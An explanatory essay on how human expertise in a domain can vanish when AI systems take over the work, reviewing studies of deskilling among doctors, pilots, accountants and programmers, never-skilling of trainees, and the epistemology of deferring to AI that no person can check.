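# When only an AI system understands a domain

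## What it means for only an AI system to understand a domain

Machine-only understanding means that an AI system can do and explain the work of a domain and no living person can. A domain is a body of work with its own problems and standards, such as reading medical scans, forecasting storms or maintaining one large program. This can happen without anyone choosing it. Experts who leave the work to a system lose the skill through lack of practice (deskilling). Newcomers never acquire it, because the system does the jobs they would have learned on (never-skilling). Eventually the last people who trained the old way retire, and much of what they know leaves with them because it is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and example and never fully write down.

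This raises the factual question of how human expertise in a domain disappears. It also raises the question of whether it matters that nobody understands what the system does, if it does the work well and ranks outcomes by standards that agree with what people care about. Most criticism of AI is little help with this second question, because it concerns systems that make mistakes or serve bad ends. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, addressed the harder case in an essay, writing that people should also worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right". Harvard's internet research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, summarised the essay in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019).

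### Five tests of understanding

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, with no idea why it rains. Understanding requires a grasp of how things depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The philosopher Alison Hills divides this kind of grasp into six abilities, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes. Someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation and put it in their own words. They can reason from the cause to the result and from the result to the cause, and they can do both for a similar case with different details.

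For a whole domain of work, five tests cover much the same ground and are easier to apply. Whoever understands the domain can:

1. do the work;
2. explain why the method works;
3. answer what-if questions about cases that have not come up;
4. repair the method when it fails;
5. teach a newcomer.

Passing one of these tests is poor evidence of passing the others. A man who has cycled to work for twenty years rides without thinking. He taught his daughter to ride by holding the saddle and running alongside, and he can put the chain back on when it slips off. But if he is asked to draw a bicycle, he may well loop the chain around both wheels, which is a common mistake. He can't work out that if somebody built that bicycle, the chain would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. So he can ride, teach and make one easy repair, but he fails on explanation and what-if questions.

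People often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, and the psychologist Frank Keil has shown how wrong they can be. This is a good reason to test performance and ignore the feeling of understanding. Having the right explanation is not enough either, since a repair manual contains many correct explanations without understanding them. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that a person must also grasp the explanation, which for him means, roughly, being able to recognise instances of the things it mentions.

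Nothing in the tests rules out a machine passing them. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats understanding as a bundle of abilities and sets aside whether students, neural networks or whole communities of mathematicians have them. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to a first-person transparency about one's own reasons, and it is at least doubtful that a machine has that. Christoph Kelp argues that abilities cannot be essential to understanding, because an all-knowing being who never drew an inference would still understand everything. This dispute makes little practical difference, since a reader who denies that machines understand anything can replace "only the system understands" with "only the system passes the tests" and still face the same difficulties.

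### Four situations that look alike

The complaint that nobody understands something any more can describe quite different states of affairs, and only some of them are new.

Most often, each part has someone who understands it, but nobody understands the whole. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, described this in a 1994 book. After hearing a sociologist tell a conference that fewer than 20 percent of Americans know how their telephone works, he wondered whether he knew how his own worked. He could picture the diaphragm and the coil, but a call also depends on routing rules, echo suppression, satellites, repair crews and corporate finance. He ended by asking whether anyone knows how their telephone works.

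The software engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes the passage in *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, and adds a familiar interview question about what happens when someone types a web address and presses enter. A full answer ranges from the operating system's response to the keystroke, through the modulation of the Wi-Fi signal, to the transistors in the chip. Hochstein doubts that anybody knows all of it. He concludes that people's knowledge of complex technology has always been partial, and that AI will make this worse.

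A domain can have a single point of human understanding, meaning that only one person, or a very few, still understands it, and their departure would leave it to the machine. Peter Ludemann, commenting under Hochstein's post, recalls working in 1977 on an early all-digital telephone switch. The programmers had hoped to reduce a century of analogue telephony to tidy layers of software. When they failed, the team borrowed a veteran telephony engineer called George. Programmers came to his office all day to ask what happens next when one old device sends another an odd sequence of signals. George thought about it or consulted his binders, and they wrote his answer into the code. Software that AI agents write under one engineer's supervision can end up in the same position.

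Machine-only understanding is what remains when George has gone and a system can do and explain his job. Simon Wardley, whose warning about building software without understanding it helped prompt Hochstein's post, argues in the comments that this is a real break with the past. An executive who never looks at code relies on managers who used to write it and on senior developers who review the juniors' work. At least one of these people understands the code, or could relearn it with effort. When developers let a language model write the code and never work through the result, Wardley argues, they delegate the understanding too, and nobody they rely on has it. This seems the right reply to Hochstein, because it is harmless that no individual understands the telephone network only as long as there is someone who can find each fault. But Wardley is describing a tendency, and a team that still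 reads what the model writes can still understand its code. Mathematics in 2026, with machine-written proofs that nobody has yet absorbed, comes closer to machine-only understanding.

Lastly, a method may work even though no person or AI system can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. The manufacturer of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states in the leaflet that the mechanism is unknown. An AI system that predicts well but cannot explain its predictions is another example. Nobody has lost any understanding, because nobody had it, and people who want it must do the research from scratch.

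It can be hard to tell an unexplained method from machine-only understanding. Wardley complains that language models generate plausible explanations for code they have already produced, and a person who does not know the domain cannot tell a plausible explanation from a correct one. An outsider can more easily check a system's repairs and its answers to what-if questions. If the system patches a fault, the outsider can see whether the fault returns. If it predicts that a part will fail under a certain load, somebody can apply that load.

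### Trusting an expert whom no person can check

People often rely on others who know better, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is rational. On his account, B can rationally believe a claim when B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the work needed to know, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig believed that relativity theory was correct, though by his own account he could not read the books that support it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which is absurd. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would also have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred.

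Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or the knower is the community and no single member of it.

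Hardwig still thought that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Laypeople can check an expert only by asking other experts, so they remain dependent on experts. They are protected because experts can test one another's arguments, and biased or dishonest colleagues, in Hardwig's phrase, "will be found out".

The chain may still be sound when it ends in an AI system. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems deserve to count as epistemic authorities, meaning sources better placed than their users to get at the truth in some domain. One argument even supports deferring to them completely, because if a source is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own judgement tends to make the result worse. But once no person can do the work, the system has no human peers who could discover that it is unreliable.

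Lange adds that AI systems give few outward signs of failure. They do not hesitate or doubt themselves, and they share no framework of reasons with their users that someone could use to reconstruct a judgement. That description fits a program that labels scans better than it fits a chatbot, which can voice doubts and write out its reasoning at length. But visible reasoning may not be much reassurance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it encourages people to see a superior mind and defer to it.

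Lange rejects complete deference and proposes that users treat a system's output as one weighty reason among others. They should follow it by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the range in which the system has proved itself, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have a reason of their own that the system probably missed. This rule is sensible, but users usually need knowledge of the domain to see that a question falls outside the proven range or to have a reason that the system missed. When only the AI system understands the domain, people are left with two crude warning signs, a run of visible failures or disagreement from a second AI system. The second system may share the first one's blind spots without anyone being able to tell.

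People already defer to calculators, which *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* considers legitimate because people understand well enough what a calculator does and what it cannot do. People can also still do the arithmetic themselves, since any accountant can redo a doubtful sum on paper. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that earlier technologies redistributed the labour of producing knowledge but left people to interpret and validate the results, and it forecasts that AI may take over those stages as well. Where people still validate the results, an AI system is closer to a calculator.

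### A lost domain and an opaque model

Machine-only understanding differs from the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can tell how a neural network reaches an answer by inspecting its internals, though people sometimes confuse the two. Avigad describes the rules and representations in such networks as spread across their parameters and impossible to state explicitly. That problem concerns whether people understand the model, not whether they understand its subject, such as storms or scans. People can lack either kind of understanding without lacking the other.

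People can understand a domain even when they can't understand the model used in it. A hospital may use a scan-reading network whose workings no one understands, while its radiologists read the same scans perfectly well. The reverse is also possible, as with George's telephone switch, whose software was ordinary code that a programmer could read line by line. Without George and his binders, a programmer could still learn from the code what the switch does after the third signal, but not why it has to do it.

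The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a car's fuel gauge. The driver uses the gauge, the vehicle, to learn about the petrol, the object. An engineer could know everything about the gauge and nothing about petrol. Similarly, researchers could fully understand how AI models work internally and still leave a domain without human experts, although their findings might help people relearn it.

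### Criteria, and two ways for them to match

The question of value depends on a system's criteria, the standards it uses to rank or choose outcomes. A match between these criteria and human values is coincidental if they have agreed in the cases so far but nothing keeps them in agreement, and robust if they would still agree if circumstances or human values changed.

Suppose a system plans a town's buses to minimise passengers' total waiting time. The townspeople also care that frail patients can reach the clinic, and for years the timetable serves them well because the clinic is on the busiest street. Then the clinic moves to the edge of town, and the system cuts the route. The match between the timetable and what the townspeople cared about was coincidental. If it had been robust, the system would have kept a bus running to the clinic, and it would have adjusted the timetable again if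 the townspeople had later come to care more about noise at night.

Before the move, both systems would have produced the same timetables, so a good record could not have distinguished them, but a what-if question could have. Epistemologists make a similar distinction for beliefs. On one common view, a driver knows that the light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been green.

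Human understanding has instrumental value, which is value for what it brings about, when it lets somebody spot the threatened route in time. It may also have final value, which is value for its own sake, and it would keep that value even if the system never cut a route that mattered. Either kind of value could justify paying for a reserve of expertise, meaning people an institution keeps trained to do, check and teach a domain's work even though a system normally does it.

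## Experts who lose skill when a system does the work

Deskilling tends to reinforce itself. An expert who hands a task to a system practises it less, so she becomes slower to recall what she knows and to recognise unusual cases. She also trusts her own judgement less and defers to the system in cases she used to settle alone, which leaves her with even less practice. None of these steps looks like a mistake at the time, because the system is usually right and deferring to it saves effort.

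In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, quotes an engineer who compared growing reliance on Claude to using Google Maps. The engineer first used the map only for unfamiliar routes, then for trips where only the last mile was unfamiliar, and now follows it even on the daily commute. The comparison shows growing trust, but not whether the engineer could still find the way without the map. Studies of doctors, pilots and accountants come closer to answering that kind of question.

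### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants in which automatic controls run a process while a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes the operator's remaining work harder.

Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated system run a process may handle the controls like a beginner. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Operators also take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

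Knowledge fades as well, because recall depends on how often people use what they know. Bainbridge asked her readers to think of a school subject they had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Classroom refreshers do little good on their own, since operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Someone who has not been running the process also doesn't know its current state. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

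Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers also ask the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the designers installed the computer on the grounds that it makes better decisions than the operator.

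She also saw why the problem might take a generation to appear. The people who supervised automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand, and there was concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A good safety record under the first supervisors is therefore weak evidence about how their successors will cope. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

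Bainbridge relied mostly on argument and gave no measurements of how fast skills fade or which ones fade first. Later researchers have tried to measure both.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can raise this rate by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

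Four Polish endoscopy centres began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the date determined whether the AI was on. The doctors therefore still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards with the AI off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is quite uncertain.

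With the AI on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%. Anyone who looked only at those months would conclude that the AI had improved detection by about three points, but the rates with and without it were both below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their doctors had already become worse at working without it.

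A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the decline, because anything else that changed in the same months could have lowered the rate. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of the looking.

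Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate because adenomas are much more common in older people. More of them were men, which should have raised it. Adjusting for age and sex left the association with AI almost unchanged, but the adjustment could not cover factors missing from the records, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients. The fall was also largest at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because an unusually high rate in one quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing else changes.

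Randomisation doesn't solve this problem because it determined only which examinations used the AI after the system was introduced, not which doctors became used to working with it. A group of similar clinics without AI would have helped. If their detection rate had fallen in the same winter, the screening suspension would be the better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues call for prospective studies such as randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work under both conditions in random order.

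Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against ordinary drift over time because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but that is also a reason to doubt that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Reduced effort seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when a detection system was running. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though the study ended too soon to tell. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

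Other evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal". Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, has said that more studies are needed to confirm the effect (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news article). The Polish result justifies running better trials, but so far it is only weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse.

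### What airline pilots forget

A detection rate combines eyesight, attention and judgement in one number. Flight simulators let researchers test such abilities separately, as Casner, Geven and colleagues did in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use.

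The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, though Casner and colleagues describe them as somewhat rusty. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director is a display that shows which way to steer). When the pilots flew an arrival without either aid, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments. They were less precise with speed and altitude, and their speed control worsened during the busy moment when they broke off a landing and climbed away.

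Navigation went much worse. The researchers switched off the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate by older radio beacons. None of the pilots practised this any more. All but one could still tune the equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors that the researchers recorded. The pilots mainly struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

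The researchers also disabled the automatic failure warnings without telling the pilots, and introduced faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters drifted from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times before they resolved the problem.

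Bainbridge had expected both physical and mental skills to fade. In this study the physical ones lasted reasonably well, and a 1971 experiment found the same pattern. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but got markedly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. If this holds in other kinds of work, an expert who relies on a system may still be able to do the ordinary work, which is the easiest test of understanding, after losing the ability to diagnose and repair a fault.

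Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that any pilot's skill had declined. They also had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, and many pilots in any era might have failed to cope with a total loss of airspeed readings. The 1971 experiment did measure change, but in people who had stopped flying altogether. Supervising a computer might preserve more skill than not flying, or very little if the pilot isn't paying attention.

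About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate for themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but easily distracted people might do worse at these tasks even if they had never used a flight computer.

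### An accounting firm without its software

The fullest account of experts losing skill is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm in northern Europe under the pseudonym AccComp. The researchers went there to ask about automation in general and happened to arrive when experienced accountants were struggling with work that the firm had left to software for seven years.

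The work was fixed asset management, or tracking the value of things that a company keeps for years, such as buildings, cars and machines. Accountants record the value these lose over time as depreciation. In AccComp's country, the rules for company accounts differ from the rules for tax, so a machine may lose one amount of value in the accounts and another in the tax return. If nobody records the difference, the mismatches build up over the years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants mostly learn the work by doing it.

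In 2008 the firm began using a program called FAMSyst. An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program did nearly everything else. It calculated the depreciation, kept track of the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions that the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. FAMSyst was not an AI system, and it could show its users the logic behind its calculations.

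The program worked so well that the accountants stopped checking it and rarely opened its explanations, although they were legally responsible for the reports. When the tax office asked a question, an accountant called Mary pasted in the program's suggested reply. Her colleague Amy often stopped listening during internal training because the program already contained the rules. AccComp had seen some risk in this and appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. But it encouraged the others to take such courses and didn't require them to, and it never tested what they knew, so in effect the firm relied on one person to understand the rules.

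To simplify the firm's computer systems, managers replaced FAMSyst in 2015 with a general accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old program. The accountants had to go back to Excel, and the key user, who disliked the decision, soon left. Some months later the tax agency and several clients began asking why balance sheets did not match.

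Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. FAMSyst had always done it automatically, and Amy said the accountants "didn't even know" it should be done. This is a more serious loss than forgetting how to do a task, because someone who still knows the task exists can look it up or ask for help. When Carol, who ran the unit and knew the work well, asked one of the accountants where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

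AccComp called in the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing differences with an Excel model and produced correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The staff then began relearning the work. They could still read old client records in an offline copy of FAMSyst, and they worked backwards from its spreadsheets to its method, which was enough for fairly simple cases. They also read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but this time the managers wanted the team to keep the knowledge.

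Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern that management theorists call "shifting the burden". A tired person who drinks coffee feels better at once and has less reason to fix the habits that cause the tiredness. At AccComp, mastering fixed asset work would eventually have made it lighter, but the software did so immediately, so the accountants had little reason to master it. The managers saw good results and no errors, so they had no obvious reason to spend money on maintaining skills that nobody seemed to need.

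Most of this fits the loop at the start of this section, but there is little evidence of falling self-confidence. The accountants were content while FAMSyst was running. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said that "there was no danger" because the program worked, and described feeling unsure of herself only after it was gone. Trust in the program was enough to make the accountants stop practising, even without doubts about their own abilities.

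The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people. Many were recalling events from years before, and only four employees had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Their accounts agreed with one another and with what other staff said, but the researchers had no measurements of skill from before or during the FAMSyst years and could not say when it was lost. Some of the gap was not deskilling, because Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points that Sue once knew. Still, unlike the colonoscopy study, the case includes a particular job that went undone because nobody remembered it.

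### What professionals fear

In a March 2026 survey, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Ipsos carried out the survey for Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference tools to clinicians. The sample was 355 clinicians and 254 patients across the United States, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. The share of doctors who used AI several times a day still rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

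A 2026 survey by the American Medical Association found that 88% of physicians were at least "mildly" concerned about skill loss. Physicians early in their careers were more concerned. More than three-quarters of respondents also said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients.

Anthropic's study of its own staff is more detailed but gives no such percentage. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some described losing the incidental learning that comes from debugging by hand, when an engineer reads a lot of code unrelated to the fault and learns how the whole system works. Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for one resulting worry, that engineers need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by relying on it. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators in 1983.

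Others were unconcerned. One engineer admitted to "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills could come back if needed. Another said people who talk about getting rusty assume coding will someday return to the way it was, which this engineer did not expect. A few did some tasks without Claude to stay sharp. The staff knew their answers were not anonymous, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. The interviews also date from a time when people still supervised Claude closely. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

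None of these surveys measured anyone's skill, and fear is a poor guide to how much skill people have lost. When the researchers asked Amy whether relying on FAMSyst had concerned her, she said she'd had "no worries whatsoever". A survey of AccComp's accountants in 2014 would probably have found little fear of deskilling, although the team had forgotten a legally required part of its job. The worried doctors may have lost no skill so far, and their worry might even help to protect their skills if it makes them practise.

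### From individual experts to a profession

The evidence that individual experts can lose skill is reasonably good, especially for diagnosing faults and keeping track of a complicated process, but it comes from only 19 doctors, 16 pilots and four accountants. A profession can keep a skill that many of its members have lost, and none of the studies followed a whole profession over time.

AccComp recovered because other people still understood fixed assets. The vendor's consultants could trace the errors, Carol could recognise a bad answer, and the accountants could be sent on courses. The 747 pilots' industry likewise had simulators, and researchers who could say exactly what a pilot should have done when the altimeter lagged. Deskilling on this scale is costly and sometimes dangerous, but it is much less severe than a situation in which only a machine understands the domain.

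For only an AI system to understand the domain, the consultants and teachers would also have to lose the skill, or retire without trained successors. Widespread use of one system could cause this by reducing practice everywhere at once, including among the people a firm like AccComp would call for help. FAMSyst's vendor needed staff who understood tax law to update the program. If an AI system had been reading the new laws and rewriting the program itself, the vendor would have had less reason to employ them.

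## Newcomers who never become experts

A domain can run out of experts even if none of them forgets anything, because experts retire and never-skilling may leave nobody to replace them. Many professions train newcomers by giving them the simpler parts of the work, and employers can often hand those parts to an AI system first.

BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes how never-skilling might happen in an emergency department. A patient arrives with chest pain. In a large American study, only 5.1% of such visits ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, so the doctor has to consider several explanations and decide which to pursue first. If an AI system always writes the first list of explanations, trainees only get practice in checking lists.

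Good written work can hide a newcomer's lack of expertise. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, mention a second-year trainee doctor whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it. They also distinguish never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a faulty skill that passes for a real one.

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had practised for decades before they used AI. Samir Grover, a doctor who has written about trainees, warns that people who learn colonoscopy with AI may never develop their own systematic way of searching the bowel, because the device seems to provide one. He adds that nobody yet has definitive data comparing these trainees with people who trained without AI.

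### How the numbers run down

Suppose a domain has 100 experts. Four retire each year and four newcomers finish their training, so the total stays the same. Then an AI system takes over most of the junior work, and only one newcomer a year becomes an expert. The domain now loses three experts a year, leaving 70 after ten years and 40 after twenty. The total first falls below 20 in year 27.

For the first decade nothing seems wrong, because everyone still in the job is fully skilled and the average expert is more experienced than before. People might miss the decline because, according to the 2026 paper *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, data on AI adoption are much better at showing how people use the skills they already have than whether anyone is acquiring new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

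The example assumes that four experts retire every year, which becomes unrealistic as the group shrinks. If every career lasted exactly 25 years, retirements would eventually drop to one a year and the group would settle at 25 people. With no newcomers, fewer than 20 experts would remain in year 21, and the last would retire in year 25. Very few newcomers are therefore needed to maintain expertise in a domain, provided they really learn it.

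### Learning with an assistant that can do the task

Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested whether programmers learn a new tool less well when AI helps them use it. Their 52 participants wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

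The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the 27-point quiz, and those without it averaged about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points, or about 15% of the total, although the paper gives it as 17%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

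The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. They also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
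| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows scored about 69% on average, at least as well as the programmers without AI. This doesn't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking good questions. The groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more capable or more interested to begin with.

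The experiment tested how people learn one new tool, not a whole profession, and more than half of the participants had already been coding for at least seven years. Anthropic, where the study was done as part of a fellowship programme, acknowledges that a quiz taken straight after the task may not predict lasting skill. However, the assistant in the experiment answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which write code without making the user stop to compose a question.

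A larger experiment found a similar loss among school pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 participants. According to PsyPost, it took place at a large high school in Turkey and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had an AI tutor instructed to protect learning, so it encouraged them to work on a problem before seeing the solution. A third group had no AI.

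During practice, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues say these pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The guided tutor largely prevented this harm.

Pupils who practised with the guided tutor had no statistically significant advantage over the control group on the exam either, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Their practice scores had more than doubled, but on the exam they had to work alone. An employer who judges trainees by work they do with AI could make the same mistake as a school that looked only at those practice scores.

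### Customer support agents who kept what they learned

The best evidence on the other side is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer support agents for a large software firm as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

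To see whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers looked at outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster during outages than before they had it, but after three months they were faster. If they had only been copying the suggestions, this gain should have disappeared during outages. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the assistant's advice closely from the start.

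This evidence is weaker than it looks. Outages were rare and may not have been random. The estimated time savings were also larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%). Learning alone can't easily explain this, so agents may have had easier chats during outages. The researchers measured how long chats lasted because they couldn't tell whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem.

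Still, I see no reason to dismiss a pattern that grows with months of use. Several differences between the studies could explain it. Tsipursky suggests that feedback matters. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use the same approach with the next customer, while a pupil who copies a solution may skip the practice. No study has yet tested this explanation directly.

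The agents also had plenty of practice without help. Even when the assistant was working, it made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents adopted only 38% of the suggestions it made. Shen and Tamkin's assistant, in contrast, would write both programs from start to finish.

The skills also differed. Support agents can easily learn a good opening question or a more sympathetic phrase by copying it, because the assistant's suggestion is itself an example of the skill. A finished program shows little about how to find an error in it. This would explain why the support agents who followed suggestions most closely learned the most, while programmers who let the assistant write everything learned little.

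The effect of AI help also depends on the training newcomers would otherwise get. Before support agents had the assistant, they had short weekly coaching sessions, in which managers often told them to be quicker without explaining how. The Turkish pupils in the control group had ordinary mathematics teaching. AI help may be better than poor training but worse than decent training.

All of these newcomers still took part in the work. If the firm had let the assistant answer customers by itself, there would have been no novice agents for it to teach.

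### Surgical trainees with nothing to do

A machine that can't do a job alone can still push newcomers out of the work. Matt Beane, a researcher at UC Santa Barbara, found this in surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he compared robotic and traditional surgery at five sites over two years and interviewed people about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

Traditional open surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs a trainee, who gradually takes on more of the operation. In robotic surgery, one surgeon sits at a console and controls all four robot arms. The trainee may hold a tool that clears smoke and fluid, or just watch from a second console. Trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane says in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). When they did get the controls, the supervising surgeon constantly corrected them in front of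 everyone and kept taking the controls back.

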